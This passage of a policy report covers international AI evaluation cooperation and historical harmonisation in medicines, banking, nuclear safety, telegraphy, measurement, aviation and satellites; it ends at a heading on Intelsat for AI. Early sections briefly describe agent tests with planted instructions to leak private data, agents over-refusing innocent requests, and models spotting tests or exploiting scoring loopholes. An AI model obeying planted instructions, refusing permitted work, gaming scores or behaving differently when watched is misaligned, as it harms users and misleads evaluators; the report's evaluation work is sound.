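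*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes three kinds of task for testing AI agents for leaks and fraud. Some asked the agent directly to do something harmful. Others were innocent, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a planted instruction, such as to send private data to a stranger. The rest were innocent requests that an agent could easily mishandle, such as posting a set of messages when one of them contained a password. Singapore ran the tests with simulated tools, and Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks. Kenya and five other members translated material and annotated the results. France tried a different prompt for the AI judges, and South Korea varied the models' settings and size.

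The larger, closed model passed about 46 percent of the tasks on average, and the smaller, open-weight model passed about 23 percent. Both figures are well below those for ordinary conversation in the previous exercise, though the models and tasks were different. They also understate how safely the agents behaved, because an agent could fail by refusing an innocent request or by being unable to use the tools. The latter happened in about 30 percent of the innocent tasks in English.

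In Canada's analysis of the Farsi results, the smaller model's pass rate on tests for leaks of sensitive information was 8 percentage points higher in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team suspected that the model was worse at following planted instructions in Farsi, and expected it to become less safe as its Farsi improved. A government that looked only at the pass rate would have concluded that the model was safer in Farsi.

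AI judges did worse here than with conversations. UK AISI's shorter account, *International joint testing exercise*, reports that on average one judge disagreed with human annotators about 23 percent of the time and the other about 28 percent. In most languages the judges were too lenient.

The British institute, the EU AI Office and Australia ran the cybersecurity strand. The AI agents they tested had to find hidden strings of text by breaking into or decoding small practice systems, with ten attempts at each of 119 tasks. Doubling the text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), produced almost no extra successes. Of the two models, one usually kept going until it hit the limit, and the other tended to stop earlier.

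Some failures were the testers' fault. The instructions for one task referred to "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", which spoiled four of the ten attempts. A keyword search found possible faults in the test environment, such as missing files and timeouts, in 13 percent of one model's failures and 40 percent of the other's. The agents could still have solved those tasks another way, but their scores may be too low.

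In the detailed results of the report on the exercise, Model E got worse as the testers raised the "temperature", a setting that makes outputs more random, while Model F barely changed. The report's list of key findings mistakenly reverses the two models, and so does the British institute's summary. The members concluded that testers should try out settings on each model before a full test, and that advice holds either way. But technical staff from nine governments missed the error in review, and a regulator who relied on the summary would have been wrong about which model was sensitive to temperature.

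### From shared lessons to guidance

Members met in San Diego in December 2025 and published their points of agreement the following February. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points. Evaluators should decide what an evaluation is for before running it, and use that purpose to choose whether to test a model at its best or under everyday conditions. They should report their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work, and state how uncertain the results are. They should check the quality of their results even when money is short, and consider different languages and cultures. Reports should describe each evaluation separately and put the main findings in terms that non-specialists can follow.

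Few evaluators would object to any of this. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes the consensus as preliminary and says it reflects much of the work of the US institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, including a draft guide to automated benchmark tests.

The Network published its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026 under its new initials, NAAIMES. The document openly builds on that American draft and is much more specific than the consensus list. It is for third-party evaluators, organisations that neither built the model nor are using it, and covers tests that a computer can score.

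On comparability, the members separate scoring from prompts and settings, which the pilot had mixed together. Scoring should always be the same for every model. Prompts and settings should also be the same if the aim is to compare how models respond to them, but evaluators may adapt them to each model if the aim is to find out the most it can do. By that standard, the American and British scores on SQuAD2.0 measured different things.

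An evaluator who keeps adjusting prompts until the score rises may end up with prompts that work only on the questions used for tuning. The members therefore recommend splitting the questions into three groups with no overlap. Evaluators explore with a handful, tune their prompts on perhaps 70 to 80 percent, and keep the remaining 20 to 30 percent for the score they report. The percentages are a rule of thumb, since the absolute number of questions is usually what matters.

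Much of the remaining advice concerns failures that an average score would hide. Evaluators should check AI judges against human verdicts on a representative sample, keep complete logs, and start with small runs. They should read transcripts to see whether a model misunderstood the task, looked up the answers or found a loophole in the scoring. They should also report any sign that the model recognised it was being tested, because it may behave differently in ordinary use. A model may also recognise a test without showing any sign of it, and nobody yet has a settled way to measure that.

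NAAIMES is narrow in scope and leaves out the testing of safeguards, the testing of agents, and the interpretation of results. The language exercise dealt mainly with safeguards and the one after it entirely with agents, so the guidance does not directly cover most of the members' joint testing. The members intend to turn to agents next.

### What evaluators should share

In February the members had also listed five questions they did not agree on. They were unsure whether an evaluation should start from a theory of how a capability could lead to harm, what to test first when resources are limited, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a complete AI system rather than the model inside it. The fifth was how much evaluators should disclose, since details that let others check a result can also help someone reproduce a dangerous capability.

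UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the answers three institutes have since offered. Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible about an evaluation's purpose and methods, except for material such as successful jailbreaks and test questions on biological weapons or cyberattacks. Withholding the questions also keeps them out of later models' training data, where they would spoil the test. France's institute advises evaluators with few resources to ask what decision the work will inform and which results would change it, and to begin with light tests. For complete systems, Singapore's institute recommends realistic test environments and a mix of automatic and human scoring.

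Each of these papers gives one institute's view, so the Network still has no common rule on disclosure. Canada's proposal is also easier to apply to published methods than to confidential results. Adan and colleagues warned in 2024 that companies might be less willing to let an institute test their models if they knew it would share the results with other governments.

### The International AI Safety Report

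Before the Network existed, the governments at the Bletchley summit also commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* to give them a common account of the evidence. Their advisory panel comments on drafts, but Bengio and the other independent experts who write the report have the final say over its content. The experts assess published research and do not recommend particular policies. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025.

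The second edition appeared in February 2026, with more than 100 contributors, after two shorter updates the previous autumn. It focuses more closely on risks that emerge at the frontier of AI capabilities and gives more attention to the weaknesses of testing. Pre-release results do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use, and models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use. The Network's members are working on the same problem from the practical side. The report's panel includes more than 30 countries and international organisations, a wider membership than the Network's, but the report is no more binding.

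### Whether joint work has changed any decision

There is no clear public case of a company delaying or altering a model, or a regulator changing a rule, because of the Network's joint work. The nearest thing to outside use is a citation in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers. The paper links to the report on the language exercise when it discusses how safeguards fail across cultures. The citation shows that someone in the industry read the report, but not that any developer acted on it.

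The link to regulation is also weak. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), an analysis from the American think tank CSIS, suggested that the EU AI Office might draw on the Network's work when it prepared a code of practice for developers, if that work was mature enough. The visible influence has been that of the code on the Network, whose best-practice document cites the code's requirement that evaluations be valid and reproducible. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms that the EU AI Office was one of three members to run the cybersecurity tests, which gave it practical experience. Its staff may well use that experience when they examine a company's model, but there is no published example yet.

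The institutes have at least changed how they work together. After the pilot, they agreed on prompts in advance. After the language exercise, they used two AI judges instead of one and hid the judges' verdicts from the human annotators, who might otherwise have followed them.

A critic could fairly call these results modest, since none of this work would restrain a developer. The members tested mostly open models on mostly public questions, have published no joint test of an unreleased frontier model, and took twenty months to publish guidance on the simplest kind of evaluation.

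The best reply is that governments cannot agree on a limit until they can measure the same thing. States agreed on a common metre before they could write common specifications for goods. CSIS similarly argues that if countries measured AI the same way, they could still demand different levels of safety according to how much risk they accept, as they do with cars and aircraft. The pilot strongly supports this argument, because three competent and friendly institutes could not at first agree on how well one model did school mathematics.

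That reply is a good reason to start with measurement, but it does not excuse slow progress or show that common rules will follow. A better test of the Network's value would be whether one institute accepts another's results without repeating the work. The shared scoring rules and complete logs that members now recommend would make this easier, but none of their joint texts commits them to accepting each other's results.

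## Medicines, banking and nuclear safety: national law first, agreement later

The first AI safety institutes ran a joint test when they were about a year old. Regulators of medicines, banks and nuclear power plants worked separately for decades before doing anything comparable. In each field, states wrote their own laws and companies adapted to them. Governments sought common rules only after differences between those laws had become expensive or a failure in one country had hurt others.

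### Medicines

In 1937 an American company dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent and sold it as a syrup, and more than 100 people died. Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act the following year. The act required manufacturers to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it, but not evidence that it worked.

The sedative thalidomide led to stricter medicine laws. Doctors in dozens of countries prescribed it from the late 1950s, often to pregnant women, and it caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies. Its German maker withdrew it in November 1961. In 1962 the US Congress required companies to prove through well-controlled studies that their medicines worked. In 1965 the six-member European Economic Community adopted a directive that barred companies from selling a medicine without official authorisation,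 but each member state kept its own authority and made its own decisions.

A company that wanted to sell one drug in America, Europe and Japan had to satisfy several sets of rules. One regulator might want a year of animal tests where another accepted six months, or ask for a new clinical trial on local patients. Regulators and companies eventually founded the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals for Human Use (ICH) to deal with the problem. In ICH's *30th Anniversary Publication* (2021), Thomas Cueni, head of the drug industry's international federation, recalls the earlier requirements as redundant and conflicting.

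Medicines regulators came together more because of cost than because of disaster. Scientist Live's *Harmonisation gets approval for electronic technical data documents* lists rising health spending, rising research costs and public demand for new treatments without delay. Thalidomide had led states to write laws, and a generation later the same states began to align those laws because complying with so many was expensive.

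The European Community was the first to act, and in the 1980s it began harmonising its members' requirements as it built a single market in medicines. The European regulator, EMA, traces the plan for wider harmonisation to a World Health Organization (WHO) conference in Paris in 1989, where officials from Europe, Japan and the US discussed aligning their requirements with one another. In April 1990, 52 years after the American act, they founded ICH in Brussels together with the research-based drug companies of the three regions.

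### How ICH agrees a guideline

ICH writes guidelines on how companies should test, make and monitor medicines, but each regulator still decides whether to allow a drug onto its own market. In the terms used earlier, this is harmonisation without mutual recognition.

Members and observers propose topics each November, and the Assembly, in which all members sit, chooses among them the following June. An informal group then writes a short paper on the problem to be solved, and if asked, a plan setting out the costs and benefits. The guideline itself goes through five steps:

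1. Experts from regulators and industry draft a technical document and sign it off among themselves.
2. All members, including the industry associations, agree on the document, and the regulators alone then adopt it as a draft guideline.
3. Regulators consult the public in their own countries, and the experts revise the text.
4. The regulators in the Assembly adopt the final version.
5. Each regulator puts the guideline into effect under its own law.

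Industry helps write ICH's rules but has no vote on adopting them. ICH made the regulators' final say explicit only in 2012, after operating for 22 years.

The last step matters most, because guidelines harmonise rules only if regulators apply them. ICH encourages this mainly through its conditions for membership. A regulator that wants to join should already apply three guidelines, on how long medicines keep, the manufacture of active ingredients and the conduct of clinical trials. Once admitted, it has five years to adopt five more, which cover safety reports, a common format for applications and a shared medical dictionary. ICH also publishes each member's progress.

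The process is still slow. ICH issued a draft of its revised stability testing guideline in April 2025 and the final version on 26 November 2026, according to RAPS's *ICH adopts Q1 guideline on stability testing*. National implementation is only now starting. Domestic law can also stall a guideline late in the process. A European Commission legal review held up consultation on a draft about changes to approved medicines after ICH had spent three years developing it, according to Citeline's *ICH Seeks To Resolve Impasse Over Q12 Legal Review This Week*.

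ICH had produced 67 guidelines by 2021, and Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* (2026) lists 25 members and 43 observers. Its members saved testing time by agreeing to accept six-month toxicity studies in rats where some had required twelve months. Toshiyoshi Tominaga, a former Japanese vice-chair of the Assembly, credits the guidelines with ending the need to repeat studies in each country, so that a single set of data can win approval from several authorities.

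Measured totals for the time or money saved are much harder to find. In ICH's own anniversary publication, Lembit Rägo, who heads an international council of medical organisations, asks for a fund to study the guidelines' effects so that ICH would rely less on expert opinion. A 2017 University of Basel study found that differences between approval requirements still delayed new drugs and affected their prices, according to European Pharmaceutical Review's *Drug approval harmonisation shows savings potential*. Harmonisation very probably saved companies a lot of work, but most people who say so took part in it, and much duplication remained after 27 years.

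### Banking

Governments supervised banks nationally for much longer. The US began chartering and examining national banks in 1863, and Germany passed a general banking law in 1934. National supervision worked tolerably while most governments restricted the movement of money across borders. In the early 1970s the fixed exchange rate system broke down and international lending grew quickly, but supervision stayed national.

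On 26 June 1974 the German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a medium-sized bank in Cologne that had lost heavily on foreign exchange. It was late afternoon in Germany but still morning in New York. Suppose an American bank had agreed to sell Herstatt 25 million marks for $10 million. It would have paid the marks in Frankfurt that morning and expected the dollars in New York a few hours later. When Herstatt closed before paying the dollars, the American bank would have stood to lose most of the $10 million, although it had thought it was risking only a small movement in the exchange rate.

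Banks everywhere then became afraid to pay first. The New York interbank market, where banks lend to each other, came to a standstill and several other institutions nearly failed, according to Citéco's *Collapse of the Herstatt Bank in Germany*. Franklin National Bank in the US collapsed the same year. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a Basel institution that serves central banks, concludes in its *History* that the two failures exposed how poorly governments supervised banks' international business.

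By the end of 1974, the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a group of leading industrial economies, had set up what became the Basel Committee, which first met in February 1975. The economist Charles Goodhart finds that the governors were mainly worried about Herstatt, the turmoil in currency markets and whether international capital flows could last. They gave less thought to which country should supervise a bank's foreign branches, which the Groupe de Contact, a group of European supervisors, was already working on.

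The Committee's first agreement, the Concordat of 1975, nevertheless dealt with those branches. It divided responsibility between the country where a bank was based and the country where it operated, so that no bank would escape supervision. It left gaps, and the Committee rewrote it in 1983 and turned parts of it into minimum standards in 1992, each time after another international bank had failed (Banco Ambrosiano in 1982 and BCCI in 1991).

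Agreement on capital took longer because it affected competition. A bank's capital is the money its owners stand to lose before its depositors do, and it costs the bank more than deposits. If shareholders expect a return of 15 percent and depositors expect 5 percent, a bank that must hold $8 of capital behind every $100 loan pays $5.80 a year to fund that loan. A bank in a country that requires only $4 pays $5.40, so it can undercut its foreign rival. Each supervisor would like all banks to hold more capital, but each can win business for its own banks by requiring less. This resembles the enforcement problem described at the start.

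The Latin American debt crisis of the early 1980s made the erosion of capital harder to ignore. BIS's *History of the Basel Committee* gives two aims for the accord that followed in July 1988: a more stable banking system, and an end to the competitive inequality that came from different national requirements. The accord set one ratio, which banks had to meet by the end of 1992:

capital / risk-weighted assets ≥ 8 percent.

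Risk weights made safer assets count for less. A loan to a company counted in full, a home mortgage counted for half, and a bond from the government of a rich country generally counted for nothing. A bank with $100 million of each would have risk-weighted assets of $150 million (100 + 50 + 0) and would need at least $12 million of capital.

The Committee could not impose any of this, so its members had to write the ratio into their own rules. They did, as did almost every other country with internationally active banks. In September 1993 the Committee confirmed that the Group of Ten's main international banks met the minimum.

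Agreeing on a common number did not ensure that everyone measured it the same way, as the AI institutes later found when they ran one benchmark in three ways. From the late 1990s the Committee let banks use their own models for part of the calculation. After the financial crisis of 2007–09 it found what BIS calls "a worrying degree of variability" in how banks calculated their risk-weighted assets, and in 2017 it limited how far the models could reduce a bank's required capital. It began systematic peer reviews of members' rules only in 2012. Many members made their rules more consistent during those reviews, which suggests that inconsistencies had gone uncorrected for years.

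### Nuclear power safety

The Soviet Union opened the first nuclear power station to supply a public grid in June 1954. That year, the US let private companies build reactors under federal licences, and Britain introduced licensing in 1959. Reactors were national projects closely linked to weapons programmes, and a plan for international control of atomic energy had already failed in 1946. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, wrote safety standards, but states could generally choose whether to apply them to their own power plants.

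Even a serious accident could leave nuclear safety under national control. Most people still saw it as a national problem in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down. In response, American operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect and advise one another.

The explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 spread radioactive material across much of Europe, and the Soviet government admitted the accident only after Swedish monitors detected the fallout. Two treaties followed within five months. One requires states to give notice of accidents that could affect other countries and the other commits them to help in an emergency, but neither deals with how safely a state runs its plants.

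The operators acted next, founding the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow on 15 May 1989. In 1992 WANO sent an international team to review a plant for the first time, at Paks in Hungary. It now has more than 125 members, who run more than 460 reactors. According to World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO*, many of its programmes were modelled on the American institute's, so the design of the international body drew on ten years of experience in one country. One industry leader described its work as "largely unpublicized", which probably helps operators speak frankly but gives outsiders little to judge.

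Governments took longest to agree on nuclear safety. An IAEA conference in 1991 concluded that states should remain the main enforcers of safety but also needed a common international approach. *International convention on nuclear safety*, by Jankowitsch and Flakus, describes the seven expert meetings that followed between May 1992 and February 1994, each with delegates from more than 40 countries. The experts chose general principles over technical detail and took most of them from a safety document the IAEA was already preparing. Representatives of 84 countries adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety without a vote on 17 June 1994, and it entered into force in October 1996.

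The *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) obliges each party to have safety laws, a licensing system, inspections and penalties. Its preamble reaffirms that responsibility for nuclear safety "rests with the State having jurisdiction". A party must upgrade an unsafe plant or plan to close it, but it may consider "the whole energy context" and the social and economic effects when it sets the closure date. A government that needs the electricity can therefore delay closure for a long time without clearly breaking the treaty.

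The nuclear safety convention relies on peer review instead of enforcement. Reviews normally take place every three years, on a timetable set out in the IAEA's *The Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS)*. About seven and a half months before the review meeting, each party submits a report on how it meets its obligations. The other parties can send written questions until four months before the meeting, and answers are due a month before it. At the meeting, groups of countries discuss each report and agree by consensus on challenges and good practices for each country. There are no international inspectors, and the treaty has no provisions for verification, according to NTI, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear security.

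The Contracting Parties' *Summary Report* (2026) records that 87 of the 98 parties attended the review round that ended in April 2026. The parties had sent one another 5,481 written questions, of which 79 went unanswered. Thirteen parties submitted no report, and the parties warned that incomplete participation makes the review less effective.

The thirteen missing reports are less worrying because none of those countries has a nuclear power plant. It matters more that China, which has one of the largest nuclear programmes, sent its report late, and that Bangladesh, which is building its first plant, did not answer the written questions it received. Peer review also depends on a state controlling its own plants. The *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) said that Russia's presence at Zaporizhzhia prevented Ukraine's authorities from regulating the plant effectively.

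The IAEA says the convention has improved safety, on the grounds that states assess themselves, read one another's reports and share good practice. These are sensible reasons to expect an improvement, but they describe the process and include no measurement of its effect on plants.

### The intervals

For each history above, the table uses the first national licensing law, the crisis most closely linked to later rules, and the first body and main set of rules that several countries shared.

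| | Medicines | Banking | Nuclear power safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| National licensing law | 1938 (US) | 1863 (US) | 1954 (US) |
| Crisis | Thalidomide, 1961 | Herstatt, 1974 | Chernobyl, 1986 |
| Common body | ICH, 1990 | Basel Committee, 1974 | WANO, 1989 |
| Main common rules | Clinical practice guideline, 1996 | Capital accord, 1988 | Convention on Nuclear Safety, 1994 |
| National law to common body | 52 years | 111 years | 35 years |
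| National law to common rules | 58 years | 125 years | 40 years |
| Crisis to common rules | 35 years | 14 years | 8 years |

These figures vary a good deal with the dates chosen, so they support "decades" but nothing more precise. ICH came 25 years after Europe's directive of 1965, and the Basel Committee came 40 years after Germany's banking law of 1934. Britain gave its bank supervisors a general licensing law only in 1979, when the Committee already existed, so national law did not come first everywhere in banking. If the IAEA counts as the common body for nuclear safety, the gap there shrinks to three years, although another 37 passed before states accepted a binding treaty on the safety of their plants.

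### What the national years were worth

The delay had benefits. By 1990 the FDA had nearly three decades of experience judging whether trials showed that a drug worked, and European regulators had already worked on harmonising their requirements with one another. The officials who met at ICH knew which tests caught dangerous drugs and which mainly added paperwork. In nuclear safety, WANO's programmes and the convention's principles came from methods that operators and regulators had already used.

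National law also supplied the means to enforce the common rules. National regulators can fine a company or close a plant under laws that their legislatures passed and their courts interpret, whereas ICH, the Basel Committee and the meetings under the nuclear convention have no such powers. A common body created before those regulators existed would have needed enforcement powers of its own, which states rarely grant, or would have had to wait a long time for its members to set up regulators.

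Deciding separately can also keep one country's mistake from spreading to others. The FDA did not approve thalidomide in the early 1960s, because its reviewer Frances Kelsey kept asking the company for better evidence of safety while other countries were selling the drug. If the US had accepted European approvals in 1960, many American children would have been born with the injuries thalidomide caused elsewhere. But many children in other countries would have escaped harm if their governments had applied Kelsey's standard, so whether common rules would have helped depended on whose rules they were. Similarly, banks in many countries were following common rules when they entered the crisis of 2007–09 with too much debt.

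Despite these benefits, putting national law first also meant that drug companies repeated trials and animal tests, patients waited longer for effective drugs, and countries competed by letting their banks hold less capital. Some of the harm also came from gaps between jurisdictions. Better national supervision might have limited Herstatt's losses, but no single country could decide how to protect payments that began in Frankfurt and ended in New York.

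### Whether agreement could have come sooner

Countries probably could not have agreed on a full set of common rules for medicines in the 1960s. Regulators were still learning what made a good trial, and European states had not aligned their own requirements. Vamvakas writes in *EU Perspective on ICH* that a harmonised European market had "appeared almost impossible a few decades ago". But countries could take smaller steps, and in 1968 ten of them began to pool reports of side effects through the WHO, seven years after thalidomide was withdrawn and 22 years before ICH was founded. ICH did not agree on a common format for applications until 2000. That format required no agreement on how safe a drug must be, so there seems to have been no scientific reason to wait so long.

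In banking, there was little to coordinate before the 1970s, and central bank governors acted within months of Herstatt's failure. The capital accord is a better candidate for a late agreement. Supervisors already had a committee that met several times a year, but its members agreed on a capital ratio only after a debt crisis and a joint proposal from the American and British authorities in 1987. The other countries then had a strong reason to join, because their banks did business in New York and London.

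The nuclear case gives the clearest evidence of a missed opportunity. In 1984 and 1985 the IAEA published voluntary guidelines on emergency assistance and on reporting accidents, so much of the drafting was done before Chernobyl. States turned the ideas into treaties within five months of the accident. Before it, they had lacked the will to commit themselves. A treaty on the safety of the plants themselves, however, was hardly realistic before the late 1980s, because it required the Soviet Union and its successors to discuss their reactors openly.

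Narrower forms of cooperation, such as sharing warnings and agreeing on formats, could plausibly have begun years earlier in medicines and nuclear power. But common standards for what counts as safe depended on experience, political openings or pressure from powerful states, so an earlier attempt to agree on them might well have failed.

These three histories also make the national-first sequence look better than it is, because in all of them states eventually agreed. Suppose ten technologies began with separate national rules, and five reached common rules after 40 years while the other five never did. Someone who studied only the first five would report a delay of 40 years and miss the cases where states never agreed. Genetically modified crops, on which the US and the EU still have very different rules, would be among the cases missed.

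The sources are also biased, because ICH, BIS, the IAEA and WANO wrote much of the history of their own work and each has an interest in presenting its founding as timely and its results as good. The dates in the table are reliable, but claims about what harmonisation achieved need more independent support than they have.

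## Telegraphy, measurement, aviation, satellites and computer emergencies: early international bodies

Countries regulated medicines, banks and nuclear power plants separately for at least 35 years before they had a common body for each. Governments moved much faster in some other fields. Twenty states shared one telegraph convention by 1865, sixteen years after the first international telegraph treaty. In 1964, a group led by the United States agreed on how to own and run a global satellite system before the group had launched any satellites.

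A telegram, a satellite signal or an attack on a computer network often started in one country and ended in another, so neither country could manage it alone. This helped the founders of these bodies cooperate, though they were probably no more generous than those in banking.

### Telegraphy

In 1852 a telegram from Paris to the German state of Baden stopped at a station in Strasbourg. A French clerk wrote the text on a special form and handed it across a table to a colleague from Baden, who translated it into German and sent it on. *Pre-1865 International Telegraph Agreements*, a history by the International Telecommunication Union, describes this station and the treaties of the time.

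Prussia took the lead in negotiating telegraph treaties because other states lay between Westphalia and the rest of its territory. By the end of the 1840s it had signed fifteen with other German states, and on 3 October 1849 it signed one with Austria. Clerks from both countries worked at a shared station in Oderberg. Austrian telegrams had priority on even dates and Prussian ones on odd dates.

With a separate treaty for each pair, the twenty states of 1865 could have needed up to 190 treaties on telegraph prices and technical matters. Groups of states formed unions instead. Austria, Prussia, Bavaria and Saxony founded the first in 1850. The General Imperial Journal of Laws and Government's *State Treaty between Austria, Prussia, Bavaria and Saxony of 25 July 1850* gives the aim as a telegraph system "regulated by standard rules". Belgium, France, Sardinia and Switzerland founded a second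 union in 1855.

The 1850 treaty covered only international messages and left each member free to run its own network. It also provided for regular conferences to revise the rules and allowed other states to join. In 1857 the members put lasting principles in a convention and working rules in separate documents, which they could update more often.

Some states belonged to both unions, and others signed conventions with members of the other union, so a telegram could fall under three similar but inconsistent sets of rules, depending on its route. Switzerland took the lead in merging the unions, according to *Bringing together the two large electric currents that divide Europe* by Balbi, Calvo and colleagues.

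The merger took place at a conference in Paris, held from 1 March to 17 May 1865 according to ITU's *Foundations for international cooperation and communications*. The delegates founded the International Telegraph Union. ITU recounts that they agreed to replace charges by area with a single charge for each country, with a few exceptions, and listed the tariffs for cross-border messages in one table, in French francs. The union had no permanent office until 1868.

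Most of the governments in Paris ran their countries' telegraph networks, so they could carry out what they had agreed. Britain, where private companies still ran the telegraph, took no part. The union was early only in a limited sense, since national networks had existed for about twenty years and the convention applied to them only where messages crossed a border.

### Measurement

In measurement, the international body came before the main national laboratories. *The Metre Convention*, by the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), lists seventeen states that signed the convention on 20 May 1875, including France, Germany, Russia and the United States. They agreed to set up and jointly fund the BIPM as a permanent scientific bureau in Paris. Germany opened its national physics laboratory in 1887, Britain in 1900 and the United States in 1901. Before then, all three had weights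 and measures offices but no research laboratories of this kind.

The bureau passes all five checks for built-in cooperation. Member states jointly controlled and funded it, its work was international by definition, its main output was a shared set of standards, and no government could rewrite the convention alone.

Scientists who measured the shape of the Earth had asked for such a body at a conference in Berlin in 1867, because they needed surveys from different countries to fit together. The French government responded by setting up an international commission. France gave up sole control of the metre, and in return other countries accepted a French unit as the common one. Joining was also easier because members did not have to use metric units at home. The United States, which still measures road distances in miles, joined at once. Britain joined in 1884, according to the UK Metric Association's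 *First international prototypes*.

Terry Quinn, a former director of the bureau, writes that its founders had no precedent for the laboratory, staff and instruments they had to assemble. They also defined the metre at 0°C, and many early staff fell ill from working in cold, damp rooms.

Countries that shared units were not obliged to trust each other's measurements. Worldwide mutual recognition came only in 1999, 124 years after the convention. CIPM's *Mutual recognition of national measurement standards and of calibration and measurement certificates* (2003) sets out the arrangement, which the committee overseeing the bureau drafted and the directors of national laboratories signed.

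Laboratories earn recognition by measuring the same object and comparing their results with a reference value. If a laboratory's result is x and the reference value is r, its deviation is

d = x − r.

Laboratories treat a result as consistent with the reference if the absolute value of d is no larger than the uncertainty of the comparison. Suppose the reference length of a steel block is 100.0000 mm and the uncertainty of the comparison is 0.0003 mm. A laboratory that reports 100.0002 mm agrees with the reference, but one that reports 100.0009 mm does not and must find the error or claim less precision.

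This takes a lot of work. By 2016 the laboratories had registered almost 1,400 comparisons and over 24,000 measurement capabilities (CIPM, *Recommendations from the Working Group on the Implementation and Operation*, 2016). Coverage grew from 38 states and two international organisations at the start to 258 institutes by January 2021 (BIPM, *Revised CIPM MRA documents*, 2021).

### Aviation

European governments first tried to agree on rules for aircraft at a conference in Paris in 1910, seven years after the first powered flight. Delegates made good progress on technical matters such as registration and pilots' licences. But they could not agree whether a state had to let foreign aircraft fly over its territory on the same terms as its own. The conference adjourned and never resumed.

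By the end of the First World War, governments knew that foreign aircraft could be dangerous. The Paris Convention of 1919 settled the dispute over who controlled airspace by giving every state full sovereignty over its own. It also created an international commission that could amend most of the technical annexes by a three-quarters vote, without a new treaty.

The United States had one of the world's largest aviation industries but stayed outside the commission, the main international body, for two decades. It signed the convention but never ratified it, partly because the commission was linked to the League of Nations. It passed its own federal aviation law in 1926 and later joined a separate convention for the Americas.

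The Chicago Convention of 1944 replaced the Paris Convention and brought in the United States. States agreed on minimum technical standards and created what became the International Civil Aviation Organization, but they could not agree on who could fly which commercial routes. The United States, which had most of the long-range aircraft, wanted open competition, while Britain wanted an international authority to divide up the traffic. Governments left most route rights to bilateral agreements.

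Certification stayed national. The state that registers an aircraft certifies it as airworthy, and other members must accept the certificate if the state's requirements meet the international minimum. A state that departs from a standard is supposed to notify the organisation. Accepting other states' certificates saves a lot of repeated work, but it depends on trust in the certifying regulator. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, China and the EU grounded the model before the American regulator did. The EU's regulator then did its own review before letting the aircraft fly again.

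### Satellites

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, but the United States led in communications satellites. In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private company with a mandate to build a global system with other countries. According to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Hadshar, 2025), the government did this because it wanted a quick victory in the space race and influence in developing countries, and because it expected that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a monopoly that served only rich countries.

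The United States had the money and technology to build the satellites alone. But it needed other countries to build ground stations, or let American companies build them, and a system imposed on the world would have been poor propaganda. It negotiated with western European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia, and kept the talks out of the United Nations because it expected the Soviet Union to cause delays there and developing countries to demand one vote each.

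The interim agreement that created the organisation later known as Intelsat opened for signature on 20 August 1964, two years after the US Congress had acted. Under the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966), each signatory's quota set its share of the costs and its votes. The American quota was 61.0 percent, and the next largest, the British, was 8.4 percent. Comsat managed the system under a committee of the signatories.

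The committee was supposed to seek unanimity. If it failed, these rules applied:

| Type of decision | Requirement | What this meant at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Majority of votes cast | The US could win alone, but needed others present for a quorum |
| Fourteen important subjects, such as budgets and launches | 12.5 votes more than the largest member's vote (73.5) | The US needed at least one European vote |
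| Some of those subjects, after 60 days without a decision | 8.5 votes more than the largest member's vote (69.5) | The US needed only Canada, Australia and Japan |

Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 votes, so European governments could delay certain decisions but not block them forever if those three countries sided with the United States.

New members could hold no more than 17 percent in total, and every founder's quota would shrink in proportion to make room for them. The American share could therefore fall no lower than

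61.0 × 0.83 = 50.6 percent.

Hadshar gives the initial American share as 60.1 percent, but the figure in the treaty's annex is 61.0. The difference matters because the share could have fallen just below half if it had started at 60.1 percent.

### Why the first satellite agreement was temporary

European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology. A permanent treaty in 1964 would have fixed the terms when their bargaining position was weakest. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans accepted American control in exchange for a promise to renegotiate. The United States cared most about the early decisions, especially the choice of satellite, and was willing to give up influence later.

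The treaty gave the committee until January 1969 to recommend permanent arrangements and required the United States to call a conference within three months of the committee's report. Governments aimed to have the new terms in force by January 1970. But the interim agreement would stay in force until its replacement took effect, so delay favoured the United States.

The permanent terms came into force about three years later than the parties had hoped. Japan and Australia offered a compromise in 1970, delegates agreed on a text in May 1971, and it took effect in February 1973. The agreement capped the American vote at 40 percent, ended Comsat's management after a transition that lasted until 1979, and created a procedure for states that wanted separate regional systems. It also added an assembly in which each state had one vote.

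Under the temporary agreement, Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969. In the promised renegotiation, the United States lost much of its formal control. Intelsat later faced competition from regional satellites and fibre-optic cables, and its members privatised it in 2001.

### Proposals to copy Intelsat for AI

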